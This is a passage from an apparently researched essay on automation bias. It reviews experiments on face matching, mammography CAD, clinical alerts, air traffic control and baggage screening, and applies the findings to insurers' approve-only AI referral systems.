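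Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, tested what happens when the labels are usually right. In five experiments, participants judged 84 pairs of faces alone. They then judged another 84, and some of them saw simulated software's verdict on each pair. In the first experiment, the software was right 97.6% of the time. Its users' accuracy rose from 75% to 83%, while a control group without the software did not improve. The users would have reached 97.6% by accepting every verdict.

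Participants often overruled the software when it was right and missed its mistakes. In the last experiment, one version of the software made errors only on easy pairs, which about 90% of people or more judge correctly on their own. Participants were still less accurate on those pairs when they saw the software's wrong answer. But software that was right only 55% of the time did not make them less accurate, even when they didn't know how unreliable it was, so they were not following it blindly. Carragher and Hancock conclude that people had little insight into whether the software was right on any particular pair.

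The software in these experiments returned "same" as often as "different", so any shifts it caused in the criterion were in opposite directions and could cancel out. Carragher and Hancock found no overall effect on the criterion. In an approve-only queue, every referral points towards refusal, so similar shifts on each file would add up.

In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) ran three more face-matching experiments, with 94, 78 and 75 participants and an AI that was right about 93% of the time. People again did much worse when the AI was wrong. Telling them that its accuracy was 95%, or only 70%, made no significant difference. Showing a similarity score beside the verdict made them more certain and slightly more accurate overall, but did not help them catch the AI's mistakes.

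In the second of these experiments, participants saw blocks of 40 pairs in which 50%, 10% or 5% showed different people, and nobody told them the proportions. They leaned towards answering "match" in the blocks with few mismatches, which suggests that people can pick up the base rate of a queue by working through it. If clinicians do the same, they have already made the justified update before they think about what the software did, so double counting can occur. The evidence is limited, since the 10% and 5% blocks contained only four and two mismatches, and each block used different faces.

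### Anchoring on a number and the effort of disagreeing

Some software gives the reviewer a number instead of a yes or no. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology professionals, most of them with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In their final answers, they gave an average weight of 0.55 to their own earlier estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. The AI's weight was 0.48 for the half of the images with a ten-second limit and 0.41 for the half without one.

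A weight of 0.44 may not be too much. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that a weight of about half is reasonable when advice is well intended and independent. The AI also made the professionals' estimates more accurate overall. However, they moved towards the AI's estimate even when it was poor, though less than when it was good, and this is a clearer sign of bias.

Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for a type of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), a professional who had been right without the AI switched to the wrong side, in line with the AI. In 29 others, a professional switched from the wrong side to the correct one with the AI's help. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of these changes may have happened only because people can judge the same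 image differently the second time.

The effort of disagreeing can also shift the criterion. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, including some wrong ones. Half of the workers only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one. Those with the extra task let more wrong figures through but rejected fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower.

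For an insurer, the paperwork required for each outcome may therefore matter as much as the referral. If a clinician can approve with one click but must write a justification to refuse, the difference in effort favours approval and may offset the referral's influence towards refusal. If the software drafts the refusal letter in advance, it removes that offset.

Beck and colleagues also found that workers with a favourable view of AI missed more of its errors. Wrong suggestions at the start of the task did not make people more careful later, and a bonus for the most accurate workers had no clear effect. Workers caught 82% of mistyped numbers, but only 31% of the errors they had to understand the reporting rules to spot. A wrongly referred insurance request may often be harder to catch in the same way, because the clinician has to see that the software misapplied a rule.

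### Experiments with a bare referral

Fewer experiments test what people do when they learn only that the AI has deferred a case to them. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, many of which contain no animal. They asked 198 people to decide whether an animal was present in 80 photographs that an AI had deferred to humans because it was unreliable on them. Each person saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a message that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction and 20 with both.

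With no message, people were right 58.4% of the time, on images where guessing would give 50%. With only the message that the AI had deferred, they were right 61.9% of the time. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy on average. When people saw a wrong prediction without the deferral message, they were right only 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

A bare referral can therefore improve human judgement. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people who knew the AI had deferred expected a difficult image and concentrated harder, but they did not test this explanation. They also warn that the result may not hold for other data or uses.

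The Serengeti result may not apply to approve-only software. The AI in that experiment deferred when its score fell between two thresholds, so a deferral meant that the image was difficult and favoured neither answer. Approve-only software may instead refer a request that it would confidently have refused. A clinician who learns that the software referred a request therefore has reason to look harder, as the volunteers may have done, but also reason to suspect the request. Bondi and colleagues measured accuracy and did not report whether the message made people readier to see an animal, so the experiment doesn't show how a referral affects the criterion.

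The study gives evidence against the assumption that human and AI errors are independent. When people did not see the AI's prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the images that the AI had classified correctly but on only 50.5% of those it had got wrong. If the same pattern holds for insurance requests, clinicians will be least accurate on the requests that the software wrongly refers.

A study of clinicians suggests that a message without a verdict can also push decisions in one direction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment on simulated patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden and dangerous loss of lung function. An AI made a separate prediction for each of three possible causes, and the clinicians decided which to treat. In one version, the researchers withheld predictions that were likely to mislead and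 told the clinicians that the AI had abstained. This reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians more often failed to treat a cause that the patient had.

The researchers did not tell the clinicians to treat less, and an abstention was not a recommendation to do so. Perhaps some clinicians took the lack of a positive prediction as a sign that the cause was absent. If an insurer's clinicians similarly take a missing approval as a sign against a request, they will refuse more requests. But the settings differ, because an abstention could replace either a positive or a negative prediction, while approve-only software withholds only approval.

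### How far the evidence carries over

None of these experiments had reviewers check cases from software that could approve but not refuse. The experiments with explicit verdicts show that a label can shift a reviewer's criterion, but a referral is vaguer than a verdict. At the middle threshold, 69% of referred requests are valid, so a clinician who takes "referred" to mean "should be refused" misreads it. A volunteer who sees "different people" in the experiments has understood the label correctly. A bare referral also gives the clinician no number to anchor on.

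Repetition may weaken the effect too. In the face-matching experiments, the label changed from one pair to the next, so it stood out. Clinicians who review only referrals see the same label on every file and may stop noticing it. They would still learn the base rate, but they might not count the referral again as evidence on each file. Clinicians who also review requests that never went through the software would be reminded of the difference every day.

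The experiments with verdicts apply more directly when the referral includes extra information. A score could act as an anchor, as the AI's estimate did for the pathologists. A note that a criterion is "not met" is a verdict, even if the software has no power to refuse. The wording of the referral may also matter. DWP staff who review a request flagged for possible fraud are closer to the volunteers who saw "different people" than to those who learned only that an AI had deferred. If staff know about the flag, they may need less evidence to decline an advance, which could explain part of the higher fraud rate DWP reported among flagged requests.

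## How reviewers treat what the AI did not flag

A referral can push a reviewer towards the reserved action, and the absence of a flag can push them away from it. A radiologist may see AI marks on two spots of a scan and none on the rest. An insurer's clinician may open a forty-page file in which software has highlighted a few passages. Both have to judge what the software left unmarked as well as what it marked.

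Psychologists who study cockpits call it an omission error when a person misses a problem because an automated aid failed to point it out, and a commission error when a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid.

A tool that can only add warnings hides nothing, but it can still cause omission errors if the reviewer examines the unflagged cases less carefully than before. Reviewers have a good reason to do this. In the earlier screening example, about one in twenty of the flagged scans shows cancer, compared with about one in 1,500 of the others, so a radiologist with limited time should spend more of it on the flagged scans.

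A tool that only adds flags can help or hurt, depending on how many cancers it misses. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 80% of cancers, or 48 of the 60 in that example. With the tool, the same radiologist finds 90% of the flagged cancers but only 50% of the others. If the tool flags 90% of cancers, the radiologist finds about 52. If it flags only 60%, the radiologist finds about 44, fewer than without the tool.

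### Missed events in the flight simulator

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students operated a simple flight simulator. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also watched gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marked point. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

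The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Skitka counted any response, even a wrong one, as noticing the event, so a miss meant the student did not respond. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the same percentages for Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's 1999 paper.

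On average, these students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Believing that it missed nearly one event in five gave them good reason to watch the gauges, but they watched them less closely than the students who had no aid. Those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to miss more events.

The aid still improved the students' results overall. Those who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who didn't. They gained about eleven correct responses where the aid was right, but lost about two where it announced nothing and about four where it gave a wrong instruction. Whether the aid is worth using depends on which events it misses, because two extra missed engine fires would outweigh a net gain of five correct responses.

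Skitka then tested remedies on 144 other students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some received the usual training, some learned that they must verify every instruction, and some also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared beside each of the aid's instructions. None of this significantly changed omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of a possible six. Learning about the two types of error did reduce commission errors, from 3.84 with the usual training to 2.59.

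Training helped only with commission errors, perhaps because a wrong instruction gives people something to check. When the aid misses an event, it displays no instruction and therefore no "Verify" prompt, so people have to remember to check on their own.

It is more surprising that the second crew member didn't help, because two people should notice more than one person would. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, which may have distracted them. Skitka also points to social loafing, people's tendency to make less effort in a group. In an earlier experiment she cites, people who had to spot brief flashes on a screen in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people who did it alone.

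*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested airline pilots, who have more training than students and know what a missed warning can lead to. Pilots of highly computerised aircraft flew simulated flights with opportunities for both kinds of error. Making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, checked the automation more. This pattern comes from a later analysis and may only mean that careful pilots both feel accountable and check their instruments.

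Pilots' accounts of how they check are not very reliable either. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which a cockpit display showed a false engine-fire message. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway, but said in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. This was a commission error, but the same gap between belief and behaviour would make it hard to find omission errors by asking people about them.

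### Marks on a mammogram

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of a scan that may be abnormal, so that the person reading it does not overlook them. The mammography tools of the early 2000s were meant only to draw extra attention to such areas. They could not clear a scan, and their makers did not intend them to help a reader decide whether a visible spot was cancer.

A British trial tested one of these tools with 50 readers, who each examined 180 cases with and without it. On average, the tool made no significant difference to the share of cancers they found or the share of healthy women they correctly cleared. The trial contained few cases in which the tool missed a cancer. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) therefore used a new set of 60 cases, half of them with cancer,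 to study what readers did when the tool missed a cancer. In the 30 cases with cancer, the tool had marked the cancer correctly in 10, only other areas in 11 and nothing in 9.

Twenty readers from the trial examined this set with the tool's output. They recalled 52% of the women with cancer for further tests, compared with 76% for all readers using the tool in the trial. The new cancers might have been harder to see, so Alberdi and colleagues asked 19 other readers to examine the same cases without the tool. These readers recalled 68%.

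The table shows how often each group made the correct decision.

| Cases | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the tool marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers where it marked only other areas (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers where it marked nothing (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy cases with marks (12) | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy cases without marks (18) | 94% | 88% |

The gap is widest for the cancers on scans with no marks. None of the 20 readers with the tool recalled either of two such patients, while six of the 19 readers without it recalled one and four recalled the other. The absence of marks also had a benefit, because readers with the tool recalled fewer of the healthy women whose scans had none.

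Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Readers with the tool also did 9 points worse on the cancers it had marked correctly, where it should have helped them. That difference was not statistically significant, but it may mean this group was generally more reluctant to recall patients. If so, the tool accounts for perhaps 16 of the 25 points on the unmarked cancers. Qualifications don't explain the gap, since 12 of the 20 readers with the tool were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it.

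Six experienced readers looked at the 30 cancers again, this time knowing where each one was, and Alberdi and colleagues concluded from their answers that six were probably undetectable. Without those six, readers still recalled fewer of the unmarked cancers with the tool (33%) than without it (54%).

The set also contained far more of the tool's failures than readers would normally see. The tool had missed 20 of its 30 cancers, compared with about 30% of those in the trial. Readers had learned from the trial that a scan without marks was fairly safe, since at most a quarter of the unmarked cases in each batch had cancer. In the new set a third did, but nobody told the readers. Given what they knew about the tool, it may have been quite reasonable for them to rely on the absence of marks.

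The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how readers would do in a clinic. The study is better evidence about whether readers notice when a tool gets worse. Ten of the 20 readers filled in a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought the tool had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial because fewer of the marks were distracting. A reader who can't tell that a tool now misses two-thirds of cancers is in a weak position to correct its errors.

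It isn't clear how the missing marks misled readers. They may have stopped searching too early on scans that looked safe, or they may have seen a doubtful spot and decided it was harmless because the tool had not marked it. Alberdi and colleagues think both may have happened. In the second case, readers were using the tool for diagnosis, which its makers had not designed it for.

### Gains and losses behind an average of zero

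The British trial found no average effect, which could mean that readers ignored the marks, or that the marks helped with some cancers and hindered with others. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, went back to the paper forms on which the trial's readers had drawn each suspicious area. They left out 14 cancers that every reader had found both times. The other 45 cases contained 82 areas of cancer, and the tool had correctly marked 48 of them.

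With the tool, readers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to note a cancerous area that it had marked correctly, and 4.7 points less likely to note one that it had not. Both changes were statistically significant. The average effect on detection depends on the share of areas that the tool marks:

change in detection = share marked × gain on marked areas − share not marked × loss on unmarked areas.

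The tool marked 59% of the areas, so the average effect is 0.59 × 1.6 − 0.41 × 4.7, or a loss of about one percentage point. Alberdi and colleagues reported the same average, which is too small to distinguish from zero. With these effects, the tool would have to mark about 75% of the areas to do more good than harm. If the measure is whether readers judged the area suspicious enough to recall the patient, the gain is 2.0 points and the loss is 3.7, so the tool would have to mark about 65%.

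A better tool might help less than this formula suggests. The formula treats the loss on an unmarked area as fixed, but readers who learn that a tool rarely misses anything will probably rely on it more, so each miss will do more damage.

The forms also showed that in about one in seven of their decisions to recall a woman with cancer, readers had marked a spot other than the cancer as the most suspicious. The proportion was almost the same with and without the tool. An evaluation that counts only recalled patients records these decisions as successes, even though the reader picked the wrong spot.

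Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, examined which readers in the same trial the tool had affected. They scored each reader's unaided performance as the share of cancers recalled minus the share of healthy cases recalled. They called a cancer difficult if at least half of the readers missed it without the tool.

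The tool raised the 44 lower-scoring readers' recall rate for the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, from about 90%. It lowered the six highest-scoring readers' recall rate for the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points, from about 40%. That is roughly 32 more correct recalls in nearly 2,000 readings for the first group and 13 fewer in 89 for the second. The tool gave less help with the difficult cancers, correctly marking only 4 of the 15, compared with 37 of the 45 easier ones.

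The result for the strongest readers comes from only six people, and Povyakalo and colleagues set the boundaries between the groups after looking at the data. Some of the six may also have earned their high scores partly by luck, in which case they would have done worse the next time with or without the tool. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because a reader's score was only weakly related to the share of cancers they found.

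In their 2008 analysis, Alberdi and colleagues ranked readers on both sets of readings together, which reduced the effect of luck on the ranking. The most effective 10–20% of readers still did worse with the tool on cancerous areas of medium difficulty, even when the tool had marked those areas correctly. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that strong readers had seen so many false marks that a mark on a doubtful spot made them less suspicious of it.

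If the pattern is real, it is a problem for one-directional authority. On difficult cases, the software may most impair the judgement of a hospital's best radiologists, the very people the hospital may rely on to catch what the software misses. Giving the tool only to weaker readers might work better, but the hospital would first have to identify them.

### Newer AI and its ratings

Current AI for mammography usually rates the whole scan as well as marking spots, so a low rating is more explicit reassurance than a missing mark.

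In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested ratings of this kind in the experiment with 27 radiologists mentioned earlier. Each mammogram came with a rating on a standard scale of suspicion, supposedly from an AI. The first ten ratings were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at all three experience levels chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for very experienced ones, so even the most experienced group got more than half of these scans wrong.

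The experiment compares correct suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading, so it doesn't show how many of the 12 scans the radiologists would have rated correctly without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the figures can't be applied directly to practice, partly because the radiologists used a simulated system. Ten correct suggestions in a row had also given them reason to trust it. The wrong suggestions could be too high or too low, and part of the effect came from the high ones, which inexperienced radiologists followed more often than more experienced ones did.

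Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used real AI and followed the Swedish screening routine. Two radiologists read each scan separately, and if either flagged it, two radiologists discussed whether to recall the woman. Three radiologists read 758 scans this way, half of them from women with cancer. They read them first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with an AI score for each scan and marks on suspicious areas.

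With AI, the share of cancers that led to a recall fell from 81% to 75%. The radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found without AI and found 16 that they had missed without it. The share of healthy women they did not recall rose from 67% to 86%, and the average time for the two readings together fell from 21 seconds to 13.

Radiologists used the AI, which was supposed to help find cancer, almost entirely to dismiss suspicions. In their individual readings, they switched from suspicious to normal 168 times and from normal to suspicious only 6 times. Of the 168 switches to normal, 111 concerned healthy women and 57 concerned women with cancer. The same woman can be counted twice because two people read each scan.

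Part of this may have nothing to do with AI. The readings with AI always came second, and the radiologists may have changed their standards between readings. They had also been flagging far more scans than they would in a clinic, probably because they noticed how many scans showed cancer. With so many scans already flagged, AI could reduce false alarms much more than it could add new suspicions.

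On its own, the AI would have flagged 69% of the cancers and not flagged 96% of the healthy scans. With its help, the radiologists moved about halfway towards its rate of finding cancers and about two-thirds of the way towards its rate of clearing healthy scans. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues conclude that the AI nudges radiologists towards its own balance between finding cancers and clearing healthy scans.

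The same dependence on AI that could lower cancer detection in a laboratory could therefore raise it in a real screening programme. When radiologists first read these scans in the clinic, between 2010 and 2013, they recalled 61% of the women with cancer and 2% of the healthy women. AI that flags 69% of cancers would raise detection if the radiologists' detection rate moved towards the AI's, as it did in the experiment.

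### The Swedish screening trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's breast screening programme either to screening with AI or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every scan. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that the AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, and that one radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9 while two read those scored 10. The AI also highlighted suspicious findings, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

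The trial's final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), focuses on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that did not detect them and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These are a good measure of omission errors because they include cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed. If the AI had made radiologists careless with the scans it scored low, interval cancers should have become more common. Only one radiologist read those scans instead of two, so no colleague could catch a mistake.

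Interval cancers did not become more common with AI-supported screening. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The result met the trial's test of non-inferiority, meaning that screening with AI was not worse by more than a margin set in advance.

Several reports describe the difference as a 12% reduction. The rates correspond to about 82 women with interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the group without AI, and a difference of 11 between counts of that size could easily arise by chance. The evidence that screening with AI is at least about as safe as screening without it is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI prevents interval cancers.

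Other results also favoured AI. The ASCO Post reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do and screening detected 29% more cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* adds that false positives were no more common. In *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, Hall (2026) reports that invasive interval cancers were 16% less common with AI. AusDoc reports that the interval cancers included 21% fewer large tumours and 27% fewer non-luminal A subtypes, which tend to be more aggressive. The researchers say the findings could justify using AI in screening programmes, especially where there are too few radiologists.

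For a woman deciding whether to attend screening, these results matter more than the laboratory experiments because they come from a randomised trial of ordinary patients and measure cancers, not just radiologists' answers. AI may have wrongly reassured some radiologists in the trial, but the results show that any such harm did not outweigh what AI added elsewhere.

Newer AI performs better than the early CAD tools, which may explain much of the difference in results. Under the formula above, a tool that marks most cancers can do more good than harm even if readers neglect everything it leaves unmarked. Sorting may also have helped, because it assigned two readers to the scans most likely to show cancer.

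The trial provides less evidence about whether radiologists kept their own judgement. Suppose the AI gives low scores to ten cancers that a careful radiologist could see. One radiologist reads those scans independently and finds five. Another, reassured by the absence of highlights, finds none. If the AI helps each of them find twenty additional cancers among the high-scoring scans, both do better than they would have without it. An improved total for the whole programme therefore doesn't show which kind of radiologist it has, although only the first kind can correct the AI's errors.

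If the AI got worse, for example because the hospital bought a scanner that produces slightly different images, the independent radiologist would find some of the additional cancers it missed, while the reassured one would miss nearly all of them. In Alberdi and colleagues' first study, the tool likewise missed many more cancers than the readers were used to, and several of them did not notice.

A much larger trial began in England in November 2026 and has no results yet. It will assess whether AI can improve early detection of breast cancer, and is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, as CNA reports in *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

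### Whether a reassured reader is worth keeping

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every scan, so the AI cleared no cases on its own. A clear-only system would remove the radiologist from low-scoring scans. Opponents can argue that a human reader guards against the AI's misses, but the strength of that argument depends on how well people read scans that the AI has scored low.

Reviewers who pay less attention to scans the AI did not flag could miss cancers. In the Norwegian study described earlier, radiologists working without its scores found 107 cancers among the 70% of scans that the AI scored lowest, or roughly one for every 6,700 of those scans.

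Suppose a low score affected radiologists as much as the absence of marks affected Alberdi and colleagues' readers, who recalled 21% of the unmarked cancers instead of 46%. The radiologists would then find only about 49 of the 107, or one for every 14,500 scans. This estimate relies on a figure from an unusual set of cases and an old tool, so the true loss could be much smaller. Still, a hospital that keeps a radiologist on low-scoring scans and shows them the score may get less than half of the protection while paying for all of the reading.

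Omission errors therefore weaken the case for keeping a reader as a formality. They don't show that clearing scans automatically is safe, because the hospital would then miss the other 49 cancers too. It would also lose a chance to notice that the AI had begun to miss more cancers, unless someone checked a sample of the cleared scans.

In an approve-only system, clinicians never see the cleared cases, so their omission errors occur within the files they receive. Suppose that an insurer covers an operation only for patients who have already tried physiotherapy. The software highlights only passages that support the request, but it misses a line on page 31 that records six weeks of physiotherapy. A clinician who relies on the highlights concludes that the patient has not tried it, and refuses the request. The software cannot refuse anyone, but the patient loses the operation because it missed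 that line. The mammography studies did not test files like this one, but a clinician with a long queue has at least as much reason as a radiologist to read only what the software has marked.

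## How the number of cases and alerts wears down review

A clinician may read all forty pages of the day's first file and only the highlights of the fiftieth. After many cases, reviewers learn what the answer usually is, and they can save time by giving it without looking.

This habit can produce two opposite failures. Some reviewers rubber-stamp whatever the machine proposes, as the Cigna doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a denial may have done. Others dismiss whatever the machine flags, like a nurse who silences an alarm without looking at the patient. Both take about a second, so you can't distinguish them by response time. They need different remedies, because advice to take the software more seriously might help the nurse but would make a rubber-stamper worse.

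In an approve-only system, the routing threshold may influence whether reviewers get into the habit of approving everything or refusing everything. At the tighter setting in the insurance example, 80% of referred requests are valid, so a clinician who has stopped reading them would probably approve them all, which costs the insurer money. At the looser setting, 53% are invalid, so refusing everything is right more often than approving everything, but it denies treatment to patients whose requests are valid.

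### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a hospital's software checks 100,000 prescriptions, 100 of which are dangerous. It catches 99% of the dangerous ones and passes 99% of the safe ones, which makes it far more accurate than the mammography software described earlier. It raises 99 true alerts and 999 false ones (1% of the 99,900 safe prescriptions), so doctors see about ten false alerts for every true one.

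When a problem is rare, the number of false alerts per true alert is roughly

false alarm rate ÷ (base rate × sensitivity).

Higher sensitivity would hardly help, since catching all 100 dangerous prescriptions would add only one true alert. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 900 false alerts, leaving about one false alert for each true one.

Real detectors do worse. Screening finds three or four cancers for every 1,000 women in North America, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. At that rate, software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would raise about 32 false alerts per cancer. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) reports that explosives detectors for cabin bags catch 75–90% of explosives and give false alarms on 6–20% of bags. If one bag in a million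 held a bomb, even a detector with the best of those figures would raise about 67,000 false alarms for each bomb it detected.

An alert that is usually false can still be worth reading. In the prescription example, 9% of flagged prescriptions are dangerous, which is 90 times the base rate. A doctor who ignores every alert because most are false is making a mistake, at least if checking one takes only a moment.

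### Drug warnings

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research which found that clinicians override 49–96% of the alerts in their medical software. The paper tested two explanations using the records of 112 clinicians at a network of New York health centres. One is overload, in which people get too many alerts at once to sort the useful from the useless. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert the longer they have been receiving it.

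The software reminded clinicians about care such as vaccinations and cancer screening. The results mostly supported overload as the explanation. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians' likelihood of accepting one fell by 30%, for example from 20% to 14%. It also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

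The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference either, so a busy schedule seems to matter less than the number of alerts at each visit. But this was an observational comparison of clinicians. Sicker patients trigger more reminders, and a doctor treating a very sick patient may have good reason to put off a routine test. Overload also doesn't explain why clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders.

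The same clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of warnings about drug interactions and allergies. But overriding a warning is not always neglect. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined 7,098 alerts at a Saudi hospital, where doctors overrode 92%. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27%), as the alert recommended. If they did, they followed the advice even though the software recorded an override. But they may instead have picked whichever reason closed the window fastest, and the override rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

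Comparing patients with different histories gives a better indication of whether doctors read alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a narrow alert for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain common painkillers. Doctors accepted 63% of 2,361 such alerts, but the rate was 40% for patients who had taken a drug of this kind before and 96% for those who had not. Earlier use doesn't prove that the drug is safe, but it is sensible to consider, and doctors who clicked without reading would not have shown so large a difference. The acceptance rate was 60% in both 2020 and 2024, so these doctors did not tire of the alert.

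Other hospital alarms have more clearly harmed staff attention. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies of alerts from devices that track patients' vital signs. The effects were mainly negative in 30 studies and positive in 14. Staff ignored alarms, including some that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and sometimes switched them off.

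Bad timing can also make a relevant alert useless. A participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart for a specific reason and getting a prompt to update the resuscitation plan, which was not a priority at that moment. An insurer's clinician deciding whether to approve a request doesn't have this problem, because the referral is about that decision.

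### The dispute over "crying wolf"

When false alarms make people ignore true ones, psychologists call it the cry-wolf effect. Air traffic controllers would be expected to be badly affected. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that at the American centres that handle planes between airports, 62% of warnings about converging aircraft were a nuisance, as were 91% of warnings that a plane was too close to the ground. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in West African upper airspace as false.

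*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) found no cry-wolf effect in radar records of 497 conflict alerts at five American facilities, although 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones and no slower to respond to them. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

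On the other side, Wickens and colleagues note in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, also from 2009, that some aircraft collisions have been partly attributed to the effect. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots do a task that resembled flying while a display warned them of nearby traffic. As false alerts became more common, the students complied with fewer alerts and did better at the flying task, perhaps because they had stopped interrupting it.

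The difference may arise because controllers watch the aircraft on radar all the time, so they usually already know what an alert is about or can check it at a glance. The students had to leave another task to deal with each warning. The field study is also limited because it compared only five facilities, and a false alert rate of 47% is far lower than 313 out of 315.

If that explanation is right, the effort of checking matters as much as the share of false alarms. A clinician who receives a referral is more like the students than like the controllers, because the clinician can't tell from the screen whether the request is valid and has to read the file.

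### Baggage screening

Airport screeners can check alarms against X-ray images, but the images are sometimes hard to read. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 screeners with simulated explosives detectors of varying quality. When a detector gave false alarms on 20% of harmless bags, and only 30% of its alarms were true, screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on difficult targets. At a real airport, the share of true alarms would be far below 30%.

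In Huegli and colleagues' 2025 experiment, a detector marked where explosives might be in a bag, and screeners also had to find guns and knives. When a false mark appeared on a bag with a weapon elsewhere in it, screeners missed more knives, with a difference of about eight percentage points between conditions. Screeners could tell many of the detector's true alarms from false ones, so they were not simply obeying it.

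Huegli and colleagues nevertheless recommend sending every bag with an alarm to a second search, while screeners continue to inspect the images for other threats. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) also suggests letting the detector decide. Under this form of one-directional authority, software could order a search but not clear a bag, and screeners could no longer dismiss its alarms. A wrongly searched passenger loses a few minutes, but false alarm rates of up to 20% could cause long queues, so some countries still let screeners overrule alarms on the screen. Huegli and colleagues expect newer detectors to bring the rate below 5%.

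### Why people miss rare targets

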